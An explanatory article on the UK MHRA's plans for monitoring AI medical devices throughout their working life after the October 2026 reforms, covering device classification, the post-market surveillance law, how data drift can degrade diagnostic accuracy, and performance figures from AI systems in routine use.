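# MHRA lifecycle monitoring of AI medical devices under the UK reforms of October 2026

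## What was announced on 6 October 2026

On 6 October 2026, Lawrence Tallon, chief executive of the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), told Reuters that medical devices based on artificial intelligence (AI) will need constant monitoring after approval, instead of a single safety check beforehand. He said medicine is entering a more complex period in which some algorithms are not predictable, in that they evolve and adapt while doctors use them (Satija, 2026, *Reino Unido vai monitorar dispositivos médicos baseados em IA*). On the same day, the government accepted all 44 recommendations of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent advisory body that the MHRA had set up a year earlier.

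Tallon's contrast between one check and constant monitoring simplifies the plan. In its press release, *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), the MHRA wrote of no longer "over-relying" on one-time assessments, which does not mean dropping them. Before the Commission reported, Tallon had been more exact in remarks published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, describing a "more proportionate series of hurdles" before a device reaches the market and a "much greater onus" on surveillance afterwards. So developers would still have to pass checks before sale. Some of those checks would probably be lighter, and more of the evidence of a device's safety would come from its use on patients. Manufacturers already have a legal duty to collect and review information about the devices they have sold, so surveillance after sale is not new.

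Tallon's case for the change is that the older rules suit a different kind of product. Tallon told the BBC in September that the device framework developed largely around products such as "hip replacements and knee replacements", Eastern Eye reported. Unlike an artificial hip, software receives updates after it is in use, and developers produce it faster. In June, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, Tallon told a parliamentary inquiry that health regulation rests on four assumptions that AI will change significantly, the first being that a product takes many years to develop.

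### Which products the monitoring would cover

Whether a product is a medical device depends on its intended purpose, which is the use its manufacturer states for it. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS* summarises the requirement as a purpose related to diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, treating or alleviating disease. An AI medical device is a product that uses AI and has such a purpose. No separate statute covers these products. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* explains that the agency regulates them as a subset of medical software under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002.

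The government had several kinds of tool in mind when it launched the Commission. HTN, a health technology news site, listed radiology and pathology AI, which helps specialists read scans and tissue samples, and systems for monitoring patients remotely in "virtual care". If a tool counts as a medical device, its manufacturer must register it with the MHRA, place it in a risk class, monitor it once it is on sale and report serious incidents.

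Because the test is purpose, two programs built on the same language model can fall on opposite sides of the line if one company sells its program for typing up notes and the other for suggesting a diagnosis. The MHRA has had to draw that line for ambient voice technology, software that listens to a consultation and writes it up (many doctors call it an AI scribe). The MHRA named this technology as an area of urgent uncertainty when it set up the Commission. It published guidance, *Ambient voice technology enabled products*, on 29 July 2026, six weeks before the Commission reported.

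A scribe is not regulated as a medical device if its maker intends it only to transcribe or summarise the conversation, draft letters or propose clinical codes that a clinician then reviews. It is regulated as one if the maker intends it to support diagnosis, treatment or prevention, or if it acts automatically, for instance by placing an order that no clinician has reviewed, according to Health Business' *MHRA publishes guidance on ambient voice technology*. In that article, Tallon defended this distinction as a way to bring lower-risk tools into use faster and cut administrative work. The government had earlier pointed to trials in which scribes freed enough time for emergency departments to see more people.

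Many doctors disliked the result. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* pointed out that the NHS had previously told suppliers to register their scribes as Class I devices, the lowest risk class, before they could join its list of self-certified suppliers. It is somewhat unclear whether this has changed in practice, because Bird & Bird, writing after the guidance came out, still told suppliers that they would generally need device registration to get on the list. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, doctors and patient advocates also complained that the MHRA was relying on clinicians with no training in assessing these products to judge their accuracy.

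That complaint matters particularly for monitoring. A summary that leaves out an allergy can harm a patient much as a misread scan can, and the MHRA's position depends on a busy clinician noticing the omission. If the scribe gets worse after an update, device law does not require its manufacturer to look for the decline, and a plan for monitoring medical devices would not change that. The MHRA advises users of such products to think carefully about the information and practices they need for safe deployment, which leaves the work to the hospital or GP surgery.

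The legal definition of a medical device may change. The Royal College understood the MHRA to mean that the position of these tools would stay the same, but the Commission then recommended updating the definition so that developers can tell more easily when the law applies to them. The Commission also found a weakness in the oversight of products that already count as medical devices. Manufacturers of many AI products place them in Class I themselves, and the Commission concluded that regulators therefore know little about the products' risks and benefits to patients. It said some of these products may need more oversight before deployment than self-registration provides.

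### From the Commission's launch to the government's response

The MHRA launched the Commission on 26 September 2025 as an expert body without statutory powers. Alastair Denniston, an NHS eye surgeon and professor of regulatory science, chaired it, and Henrietta Hughes, a general practitioner and England's Patient Safety Commissioner, was deputy chair. Its members included clinicians, regulators and people from Google and Microsoft. According to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the Commission's remit extended beyond devices to accountability, transparency, clinical practice and how healthcare organisations govern their use of AI.

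Speed was part of the Commission's purpose from the start. In the launch release, *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI*, the government promised the NHS quicker access to the latest tools and asked the Commission to look immediately at technology held back by regulatory uncertainty. The Commission's formal mission included attracting investment and helping to make the NHS the most AI-enabled health system in the world. Monitoring after approval serves speed as well as safety, because it would allow the MHRA to let some products onto the market sooner.

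The Commission gathered opinions for most of a year. Its call for evidence ran from December 2025 to February 2026 and drew 761 responses, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). Denniston and others have since used a figure of more than 12,000 patients, clinicians and members of the public, which includes the wider programme of polls, surveys and public discussions. The MHRA published the ten findings on 11 June 2026. The first, in Patient Safety Learning's summary, was a call for "a proportionate, lifecycle-based approach", on the grounds that the existing framework suits static devices better than ones that keep changing.

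On 10 September the Commission delivered its 44 recommendations. The MHRA published them in a report with three chapters, on lifecycle regulation, responsibility across the health system, and trust and transparency. Lifecycle regulation means that regulators assess a device from its development to its withdrawal, rather than relying mainly on one assessment before sale. The government's accompanying release, *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, summarised the central proposal as continuous monitoring of AI devices in real use throughout their working life. The Commission also recommended that the public be able to look up safety information about a particular AI device, including any adverse incidents. Other recommendations concern fines for manufacturers who break the law, more regular reporting of how devices perform, and contracts that state what the seller and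 the hospital must each do to control risk.

The government replied 26 days later. Its full answer is a 42-page policy paper, the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), in which ministers accept every recommendation and give initial next steps for each. The response has ten priority areas. (The first version of the press release gave the number as nine, and the MHRA corrected it the same day.)

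### How firm the commitments are

Accepting a recommendation can mean anything from committing to a deadline to expressing general support, so it helps to compare the main items.

| Commitment | Date |
|---|---|
| Choose the first developers for phase 3 of AI Airlock, the MHRA's programme for testing new ways to regulate real AI devices | November 2026 |
| Issue draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices | By December 2026 |
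| Publish an early version of the implementation roadmap | End of 2026, as Satija reported |
| Consult on which AI products count as devices and in which risk class | 2027 |
| Publish the full roadmap, with timelines and responsibilities for all 44 recommendations | By spring 2027 |
| Explore staged authorisation, meaning limited and supervised use while developers gather further evidence | None given |
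| Work with partners on redress for patients, patient involvement and fair access | None given |

Apart from AI Airlock, every dated item is a document or a consultation. The guidance due by December will be a draft, which the MHRA will have to finalise later. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) still listed the guidance as forthcoming on 28 October. The early roadmap is less well sourced than the other items, because Reuters reported it but the MHRA's press release mentions only the full version.

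The 2027 consultation could be important because it covers qualification (whether a product is a medical device) and classification (its risk class). Together, these determine which products any new monitoring would reach, including whether it would reach ambient voice tools and self-declared Class I software. The MHRA plans to start with these questions because they were the subject of the Commission's first recommendation. However, a consultation is not binding, and the draft guidance on changes will come out before the MHRA has settled which products it should apply to.

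AI Airlock was the only part of the announcement that began immediately. The MHRA opened applications for the programme's third phase, which focuses on monitoring after deployment, on 6 October. Denniston told Healthcare Today that this put the Commission's approach "into action from day one". That is fair, but the programme is limited to selected developers and is meant to find out how monitoring could work. A hospital already using an AI tool to read chest X-rays would not have noticed any difference in October.

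The commitment on staged authorisation is even weaker, because the government has undertaken only to explore it and could decide against it. The promises to patients are also weak. *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Hughes welcomed a commitment to "clear routes to redress when things go wrong", but the commitment in the MHRA's press release is to work with partners to improve access to redress. Who would provide redress, and when, is left to the roadmap.

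Tallon said the government was setting out "a clear plan and oversight structure". That seems generous, since the response's timelines and division of responsibilities were still some months away. The timetable had also slipped. At the launch in 2025, the government expected a new regulatory rulebook to appear in 2026. Instead, 2026 brought recommendations for a rulebook and a promise to say by the following spring how and when the work would be done. Satija described the UK as the first country to develop comprehensive rules for this technology, and Tallon said many other countries were getting in touch to learn from it, though the rules were still at the planning stage.

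The MHRA 2030 Strategy sets out longer-term plans. The agency had published it by 20 October, when Jessica Paulsen, one of its deputy directors, went to a medical technology conference in the United States. A government release, *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026), lists the plans for devices: an adaptive framework for AI, a new MHRA Centre for AI and Digital Health, better device data and traceability, and wider use of approvals by trusted foreign regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration. The MHRA's stated ambition is to deliver a global standard for regulating medical technology and AI by 2030.

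The plan to rely on foreign approvals affects monitoring because, if the MHRA accepts another country's assessment of a device, people will mostly learn how the device performs with British patients, scanners and record systems after it goes on sale. Better tracing would help, since nobody can monitor a device without knowing which hospitals use it and which version they have.

### What acceptance did not change

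Much of what the Commission wants cannot be done through guidance. In its guidance on ambient voice tools, the MHRA states that its guidance documents do not, in general, create legally enforceable responsibilities, and that readers should treat them as recommendations except where they cite a legal requirement. The UK would therefore need legislation to require manufacturers to measure performance continuously or to change the legal definition of a medical device. New fines would also need a basis in law. The MHRA's *AI Airlock PMS Simulation Report* describes how the UK recently legislated to tighten surveillance of devices after sale, through new regulations that amended those of 2002.

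The MHRA had already begun consulting in May 2026 on separate draft regulations for the stage before a device enters the market in Great Britain, according to Zenopa's *MHRA Consults on New UK Medical Device Regulations* (2026). Responses were due by 19 June, nearly three months before the Commission reported, so respondents could not take its 44 recommendations into account. The MHRA will have to reconcile the draft with the recommendations, either by revising the draft or by legislating again.

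Ministers announced the acceptance in a press release and a policy paper. It was a policy decision and did not amend the 2002 Regulations, so it did not change the legal duties of companies with AI medical devices on the UK market.

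## Approval at one point in time and the surveillance that already followed it

The law that stayed in force after October 2026 covers a medical device both before and after sale. The MHRA's *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* describes legal duties on manufacturers to reduce risk and attend to safety and performance "throughout the product lifecycle". The release that accompanied the Commission's report, *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, contrasted continuous monitoring with "a single, point-in-time approval", which is unfair because surveillance duties after approval were already in force. It is much less clear that manufacturers had to check regularly whether a device was still as accurate as when it went on sale, and most of what is new in the reform concerns these checks.

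### How a device reaches the market

The MHRA licenses medicines itself but does not normally examine medical devices before sale, so "approval" is a loose word for devices. The manufacturer works out the device's risk class, carries out or obtains a conformity assessment (a check that the device meets the legal requirements for that class), marks the device and registers it with the MHRA. General medical devices fall into four classes, from I (lowest risk) through IIa and IIb to III (highest risk). In vitro diagnostic devices, which test blood, tissue and other samples, have their own categories.

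Most manufacturers of Class I devices do the conformity assessment themselves and sign a declaration that the product complies. They have to keep evidence for the declaration, but nobody outside the company has to read it before the product reaches patients. From Class IIa upwards, the manufacturer needs a certificate from an approved body, an organisation that the MHRA has designated to assess devices. The approved body audits the company's quality management system (its procedures for making and recording decisions). It also examines the device's technical documents, in more depth for riskier devices.

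*The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* (the 2024 Regulations) require manufacturers to keep those documents up to date. The documents include the instructions for use, design and manufacturing information, an analysis weighing risks against intended performance and benefits, and an evaluation of clinical data. For software that finds cancers on scans, the clinical data might come from a study in which the software read several thousand old scans with known diagnoses and missed 10% of the cancers. An assessor can check whether the study was sound and whether a 10% miss rate is acceptable for the intended purpose, but that rate was measured on one version of the software, with the scanners and patients in that study.

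Great Britain also accepts devices with a CE mark, which means that the manufacturer has followed the EU's rules, so the assessor may be in Germany or the Netherlands rather than Britain. According to Zenopa, the draft pre-market regulations on which the MHRA consulted in May and June 2026 would also give quicker access to devices that regulators in Australia, Canada or the United States have already approved.

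The same draft would make unique device identifiers compulsory, so that hospitals and regulators can trace a particular product. It would also require manufacturers' claims to match the stated intended purpose. This could matter considerably for AI, because a device's class depends on its intended purpose. A company should find it harder to register software as an aid to record-keeping and then advertise it as an aid to diagnosis.

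An approved body still has duties after it issues a certificate. If a manufacturer acts to fix a risk that compromises a device's safety or performance, it must notify the approved body, which must then decide whether the certificate is affected. The law therefore requires more than "a single check" for devices in Class IIa and above, but it doesn't require any independent check for a typical Class I product.

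### Why so many AI products are in Class I

The British classification rules come from a 1993 EU directive whose drafters were not thinking about AI. Under those rules, software counts as an "active" device, meaning one that depends on a power source. Active devices go into a higher class mainly if they deliver energy or substances to the body, or if they allow direct diagnosis or monitoring of vital functions. The rest go into Class I by default. A program that uses a patient's records to suggest what a doctor might consider can fall into Class I fairly easily, particularly if its maker describes it as supporting a diagnosis rather than making one.

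The EU's 2017 device regulation now puts most software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or higher, which requires an outside assessor. Great Britain had left the EU by the time that regulation applied and kept the older classification for products that take the domestic route.

Buyers have added to the number of Class I products by requiring that status, as NHS England did for its registry of AI scribes. Its October 2025 notice, recorded in the NHS's *Latest news*, called the status "class 1 Medical Device Accreditation". Manufacturers give themselves this status, so "accreditation" is the wrong word, and a hospital manager might reasonably think that somebody had tested the product.

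The Commission wanted regulators to know more about self-declared products. HTN reported that it proposed a classification system that accounts for clinical risk and the device's lifecycle and addresses the "known limitations" of self-declared Class I, while treating low-risk devices proportionately. Such a system would probably move some AI products into a higher class. The MHRA has left reclassification to its 2027 consultation, and in the meantime a product's class also determines how closely it is monitored after sale.

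### What manufacturers must do after sale

Manufacturers had a duty to monitor their devices after sale well before 2025. The MHRA wrote in *Chapter 8 Post market Surveillance and Vigilance*, part of an earlier consultation on device law, that they must "continually monitor the performance" of devices on the market. The detailed requirements were in guidance until 16 June 2025, when the 2024 Regulations made them law in Great Britain. Northern Ireland follows the EU's rules.

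The 2024 Regulations also apply to older device models that the manufacturer was still supplying after that date. According to the MHRA's implementation guidance (2025), the Regulations do not apply to devices in clinical investigations or to devices that a healthcare organisation makes in-house. A hospital that trains its own model to read its scans is therefore exempt and follows separate MHRA guidance.

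Every manufacturer within scope must have a written surveillance plan, which the MHRA's table of the main changes (2025) lists as a new legal requirement. The plan must explain how the company will collect information on incidents, side effects, complaints, users' experience and the safety of similar products, including products sold abroad. It must also contain indicators and thresholds for reopening the risk analysis, and a statistical method for deciding when incidents have become significantly more frequent or severe. The manufacturer chooses the indicators, thresholds and method.

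One clause in the 2024 Regulations seems to go further, requiring that the information a manufacturer collects allow "an accurate characterisation of the performance of the device". Read strictly, this would oblige the maker of the cancer-detection software to know its current miss rate. But the clause does not specify how often to measure performance, on how many patients, or what evidence to check the software's results against. Most of the information the plan must cover is also the kind that reaches a company when somebody else notices a problem. The closest thing to a duty to actively look for problems is post-market clinical follow-up, which is further clinical study of a device after sale, and the plan must include it only where other parts of device law require it.

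The manufacturer must then summarise its findings in a report, at intervals that depend on the device's class. Class I devices need a post-market surveillance report, while higher classes need a fuller periodic safety update report, which also estimates how many people use the device.

| Class | Assessment before sale | First report after sale | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Usually the manufacturer alone | Within 3 years | At least every 3 years |
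| IIa | Approved body | Within 2 years | At least every 2 years |
| IIb and III | Approved body | Within 1 year | At least every year |

These intervals are long for software, since a Class I product could go through many versions before its manufacturer has to write a first report. No approved body receives that report, and the MHRA gets a copy only if it asks, after which the manufacturer normally has three working days to provide it. Reports on higher-class devices go to the approved body, which must take them into account in its continuing checks. But the body has to review each report on receipt and write up its conclusions only for certain devices, such as implants and Class III devices, and most diagnostic software is neither.

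Serious incidents have much shorter deadlines. The manufacturer must tell the MHRA within 2 days of becoming aware of a serious threat to public health, within 10 days of a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health, and within 15 days of any other serious incident. The 15-day limit used to be 30 days. The MHRA's *Vigilance reporting requirements* tells manufacturers to report if in doubt and not to wait for complete information. The final report, which follows the manufacturer's investigation, has no fixed deadline.

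A manufacturer does not have to report non-serious incidents individually, but it must record them and watch for patterns. It must send the MHRA a trend report if incidents become significantly more frequent or severe than it had itself predicted, and if it also judges that the increase could significantly worsen the balance of risk and benefit.

A manufacturer that finds a device unsafe or not in conformity must correct it as soon as possible. If devices already in use could cause a serious incident, the correction is a "field safety corrective action", such as a recall. The manufacturer must send the MHRA its proposed notice to users before acting, unless the matter is urgent, and must later supply evidence that the action worked. If it takes such action abroad but not in Great Britain, for example by withdrawing faulty software from French hospitals but not British ones, it must tell the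 MHRA and explain why.

The rules are slightly weaker for CE-marked products. Their manufacturers must carry out surveillance, but the duty to update the technical documents with the results does not apply to them. The MHRA expects them to make these updates anyway, though it acknowledges in its guidance that it cannot require them to.

### Vigilance, surveillance and performance monitoring

Vigilance, post-market surveillance and performance monitoring are different activities, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Vigilance is the reporting and evaluation of serious incidents, trends and corrective actions. Post-market surveillance includes vigilance and everything else a manufacturer does to collect and review experience of its devices. Performance monitoring means repeatedly measuring how accurately and safely a device works in actual use, whether or not anyone has reported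 a problem. A manufacturer can be diligent about vigilance and surveillance without doing any performance monitoring.

Suppose the cancer-detection software used to miss 10% of cancers and begins to miss 20%. If a hospital uses it on 10,000 scans a year and 100 of them contain a cancer, the software now misses 20 cancers a year instead of 10. Those 10,000 scans therefore include ten extra errors, or less than one a month.

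In principle, vigilance should detect this. The MHRA's guidance counts a false negative as an incident if the result supports a clinical decision, and lists delayed diagnosis as an example of indirect harm. An error can be reportable even if a doctor caught it in time, because it might cause serious harm if it happened again.

In practice, somebody has to notice the error and connect it to the software. If the software misses a cancer that the radiologist sees, the radiologist will probably record the cancer and go on to the next scan. If both miss it, the patient is given the all-clear, and a different hospital may find the cancer a year or two later. A doctor there would have to retrieve the old scan, find out that software had read it, conclude that the software should have flagged the cancer, and send in a report. Even then, one missed cancer is not evidence that the software has got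 worse, because it missed one in ten when it was working as advertised.

If the hospital knew about every miss, the change would stand out, because software with a true miss rate of 10% would miss 20 or more cancers out of 100 by chance in only about one year in 500. But if staff report only one miss in ten, the average number of reports the manufacturer receives from this hospital would rise from one a year to two. Two or more reports would arrive in about a quarter of years even if the miss rate had stayed at 10%, so a threshold low enough to catch the decline would often raise false alarms.

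Manufacturers can pool reports from all their customers, but this helps much less if the software has got worse locally than if it has got worse everywhere. If it gets worse at only one of ten such hospitals, the expected total rises from 10 reports a year to 11.

The wider surveillance system has much the same weakness. Doctors do not complain about cancers they do not know about, so a user survey might well find them satisfied. The manufacturer could truthfully write in its periodic report that incidents were rare and that it had found no trend. The duty to report trends would not help, because it applies to increases in incidents, and the manufacturer can only count the incidents it has heard of.

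The 2024 Regulations contain a rule closer to what this case needs, but it covers only in vitro diagnostic devices. Their manufacturers must report any significant increase in expected erroneous results compared with the performance stated in the instructions. The rule would usually cover software that analyses images of tissue samples but would not cover software that reads CT scans, even though the two products may use very similar AI to look for the same cancer.

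With performance monitoring, someone would take 100 patients whose cancers had since been found through biopsies or later treatment, check what the software had reported for each, and count 20 misses. They could do this even if nobody had suspected a problem. Finding those patients takes a lot of work, especially the ones whose cancers the software missed, but it gives a miss rate of 20% to compare with the original 10%.

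Once somebody has that number, the existing law works rather well. The 2024 Regulations define a deterioration in performance as an incident, and under the MHRA's guidance a problem found in a manufacturer's own tests can be reportable. The manufacturer would have to investigate the decline, correct it and, if it could seriously harm patients, report it. But almost all of these duties begin when the manufacturer becomes aware of a problem, and the law is much vaguer about how hard it has to look for one.

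### How much incident reporting catches

The British evidence on this point is mostly testimony. Respondents to the Commission's call for evidence described underreporting, low awareness of the Yellow Card scheme (the MHRA's system for reports from patients and staff) and inconsistent reporting between care settings, according to HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability* (2026). Each would lower the share of errors that reaches a manufacturer. If reporting varies between hospitals, one hospital may file more reports than another only because its staff are more conscientious.

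Respondents were critical of the framework more generally. About 73% disagreed that it was sufficient to ensure standards of safety and performance, 65% wanted more done on post-market surveillance, and 61% thought the clinical evidence requirements were insufficient. These figures are weaker evidence than they look because people chose whether to respond, and those with a grievance had more reason to. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare presented the responses as showing where concerns were strongest. It added that governance, oversight or training might deal with some of the problems better than national regulation would. The responses also do not show how many AI errors go unreported.

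Incident counts alone cannot establish whether an AI device is safe. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes reports of device problems in a database called MAUDE, and it warns users that the reports alone cannot show how often an event happens or whether the rate has changed. Many events never reach the database, and it does not record how many times people used a device without trouble. A low count for an AI product could therefore mean that it is safe, that few hospitals use it, or that nobody has recognised its mistakes. This ambiguity is a stronger argument for performance monitoring than any count of incidents.

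### Is the UK the first country with comprehensive rules?

One aim of the UK's 2025 surveillance rules was to bring the country more into line with the EU's device regulations, as the law firm Kennedys explained in *UK's Strengthened Post-Market Surveillance Requirements for Medical Devices*. The UK was therefore partly catching up, which makes it hard to accept the statement by Satija of Reuters that it is the first country to develop comprehensive rules for AI medical devices.

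Those EU regulations, which the standards body BSI covers in its guide *The European Medical Devices regulations*, already required surveillance plans, periodic reports, trend reports and prompt reporting of serious incidents. They apply to devices in general, so the manufacturer of an AI product has the same basic duties after sale as the manufacturer of an artificial hip. The EU also has a law written for AI, the AI Act. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. As originally adopted, the Act treats AI medical devices that need outside assessment as high-risk.

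Article 72 is closer to a legal duty of performance monitoring than anything in the 2024 Regulations. However, the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, so manufacturers did not yet have to comply in late 2026. At that point the UK was still planning to devise a duty of its own.

The United States relies more on incident reports. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, generally within 30 days. Hospitals also have reporting duties, which the 2024 Regulations do not impose on British hospitals. The FDA can order surveillance studies of particular devices but does not require a surveillance plan for every device. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that regulators from both countries discussed their continuing work on frameworks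 better suited to generative AI at a conference in Boston in October 2026.

*Sharp focus* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the UK, the EU and the US each spent the year moving oversight of medical AI out of the approval process and into real-world use. That seems a better description than one country leading and the rest following. The British government's wording was also more modest than the Reuters report. Its press release, quoted in *Government accepts all 44 recommendations from regulation of AI in healthcare report* (Bone, 2026), commits the UK "to developing a world-leading agile approach", so the rules have yet to be made. The UK may well be the first country whose government has accepted so broad a set of proposals specifically for AI in healthcare, but other countries had rules for monitoring AI medical devices after sale before it did.

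### What would be new

Much of what the October announcement seemed to promise was therefore already in place. But the existing rules did not clearly require manufacturers to measure a device's accuracy in use at set intervals and keep it above a set level in order to continue selling it.

The Commission's proposals would move the law in that direction. They include more regular performance reports, a process for manufacturers to report a decline in performance itself and, according to Eastern Eye, the ability to withdraw regulatory approval from products that stop working effectively. Together, these would make measured performance a routine condition of staying on the market. The maker of the cancer-detection software would have to report a current miss rate on schedule, and could lose its authorisation if that rate rose from 10% to 20%, even if no patient or doctor had complained.

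The size of the legal change this requires is debatable. The MHRA could issue guidance interpreting "accurate characterisation" to mean regular measurement against confirmed diagnoses, although a manufacturer could dispute that reading. Parliament could also extend the rule on erroneous results from in vitro tests to all diagnostic software, which would be a small amendment to the text. Someone would still have to decide how large a decline is too large, and find enough patients with a confirmed diagnosis to measure it.

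## Why an AI device can perform differently after approval

Regular measurement is only worth the trouble if AI devices do get worse in use, or work less well in some hospitals than in others. The case for monitoring them throughout their working lives rests on five claims:

1. A device's performance in use can differ from its performance at approval.
2. Testing before sale cannot rule this out.
3. Somebody can measure the difference while the device is in use.
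4. Measuring it leads to a correction in time to prevent harm.
5. The benefit is worth the cost.

The plan rests on all five claims. For example, if testing before sale could rule out a later decline in performance, the MHRA could require a larger study at the start and spare hospitals the work of monitoring. The first two claims are about how the devices behave, and researchers have studied them for years. The other three depend much more on what hospitals, manufacturers and the MHRA do.

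### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in a device's inputs, or in how those inputs relate to the correct answer. It can alter the device's performance even though its code stays the same. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) sets out the consensus of an expert group that the MHRA hosted. Alastair Denniston, who chaired the Commission, is a co-author. The paper sorts drift into three kinds, using X for the inputs and y for the correct answer.

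For the cancer-detection software, X is the scan and y is whether the patient has cancer. P(X) describes how often each kind of scan occurs, P(y) is the share of patients who have cancer, and P(y|X) is the probability of cancer given a particular scan. Any of the three can differ between the patients whose data trained the software and the patients it is later used on.

A new scanner changes the distribution of inputs, P(X). Rotalinti and colleagues describe a case from de Vries and colleagues' evaluation of an AI system for breast screening on past images. A small update to the mammography machine's software slightly altered the images, and the AI system, which had not been changed, then flagged three times as many women for further tests. New laboratory instruments can have the same effect on a model that reads blood results, according to *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision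 support systems*.

A device can stay accurate when its inputs change. If a model predicts risk equally well at all ages, its predictions will be just as accurate when the local population gets older. But more patients will cross the risk threshold for treatment, so the hospital may need more staff.

A new referral policy can change the prevalence, P(y). If the NHS encourages GPs to refer people with milder symptoms, more people have scans and a smaller share of them have cancer.

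A new treatment can change the relation between a model's inputs and the correct answer, P(y|X). Suppose a hospital trained a model in 2020 to predict deaths from Covid-19 using age, oxygen level and blood results. Once people had vaccines, a patient with the same readings was less likely to die, so the model's predictions were too high. A more dangerous variant of the virus would have made them too low. Checking the inputs can miss this kind of drift because they can look normal. Doctors can also cause it by redefining a disease. If they lower the blood sugar level that counts as diabetes, the correct answer changes for some patients whose blood sugar has not changed.

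Real events often combine the three causes. Vaccination, for example, made Covid-19 both rarer and less deadly. The causes also overlap mathematically. If a cancer becomes rarer but looks the same on a scan, the probability of cancer given any particular scan also falls. Rotalinti and colleagues call it an open challenge to work out how much each cause contributes to a decline in performance. The repair depends on the cause, because a new alarm threshold may be enough after a scanner update, whereas a change in the disease or its treatment may require retraining.

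Rotalinti and colleagues suggest that gradual drift typically happens over 5 to 10 years and abrupt drift over days or weeks. The manufacturer of a Class IIa device only has to update its safety report every two years, so an abrupt change could affect many patients before the next update.

### How a fall in prevalence affects alarms

Suppose a device flags 90% of people who have a disease (90% sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of people who do not (90% specificity). A hospital uses it on 1,000 patients, 10% of whom have the disease. After a new referral policy, the hospital uses it on another 1,000 patients, 2% of whom have the disease.

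| Out of 1,000 patients | 10% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 18 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 2 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 50% | 16% |

In general, if p is the prevalence, the share of alarms that are correct is

sensitivity × p ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)].

The model is identical in both columns. Its measured sensitivity and specificity would still match the advertised figures, but only about one in six alarms now indicates disease, down from one in two. Some doctors would probably start to ignore the alarms, and the device would then do less good for the 18 patients it flags correctly.

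Whether the device has got worse depends on the measure used. Its negative results have become more reliable, because only about 0.2% of the people it clears have the disease, down from 1.2%. For a tool that decides who can safely skip a second reading, the fall in prevalence looks like an improvement. A monitoring plan therefore needs to specify which measure matters for the device's intended purpose.

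The example is slightly simplified because it holds sensitivity and specificity fixed. Patients whom GPs refer earlier tend to have smaller tumours, which are harder to see, so sensitivity would probably fall as well.

### Hospitals, staff and software updates

Three things other than drift can make a device perform differently in use than it did at approval, and they have different remedies from drift.

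One reason an AI device can perform differently after approval is that hospitals differ in their patients and data. Harvey notes that a model that did well at one hospital may therefore do worse at another, and that the decline can go unnoticed for months. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a hypothetical example in which developers train software to detect early signs of Alzheimer's disease in speech, using recordings of native English speakers from one region. When doctors use it nationally, it misclassifies unfamiliar accents and dialects as cognitive impairment. They count this as drift in the inputs, but nothing has changed over time. A clinic whose patients had those accents would have had the problem on the first day, and could have found it by testing the software on its own patients before relying on it.

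Staff can also change how they use a tool. In the Alzheimer's example, some clinicians trusted the software even when standard memory tests pointed the other way. A radiologist who has seen a program be right for a year may look less carefully at the scans it clears. The hospital would then miss more cancers even though the program misses no more than before, so measuring the program alone would not reveal the problem.

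Finally, the manufacturer can change the software. Rotalinti and colleagues classify a change in the alarm threshold as drift in the relation between inputs and answer, which seems odd, because changing the threshold alters the product and not the disease. The manufacturer knows about its own updates and can test them before release, but it may never hear that a hospital has installed a new scanner.

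### Evidence from systems in use

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) reports on four AI systems monitored for 18 to 24 months after a large healthcare organisation in Russia put them into routine use. All four had met their performance criteria before deployment. Nobody retrained them or changed their thresholds during the study, so any decline came from outside the software.

Kopanitsa's two main measures were AUROC and the calibration slope. AUROC is the probability that a system gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than to one without it. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The calibration slope is 1 if the predicted risks are spread as widely as the real ones. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. For example, if the slope is 0.71 and the system rates one patient's odds as ten times another's, the real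 ratio is about five.

| What the system predicts | AUROC before use | AUROC, first 6 months | AUROC afterwards | Slope before use | Slope, first 6 months | Slope afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
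| Adverse outcome within 30 days of a CT or MRI scan | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The outpatient system's AUROC fell by only 0.02, and the margins of error before and after overlap, so its ability to rank patients may not have changed, but its calibration worsened. The imaging system kept the best calibration of the four but lost the most AUROC. A hospital that tracked only one of the two measures could therefore have missed a problem in one system or the other.

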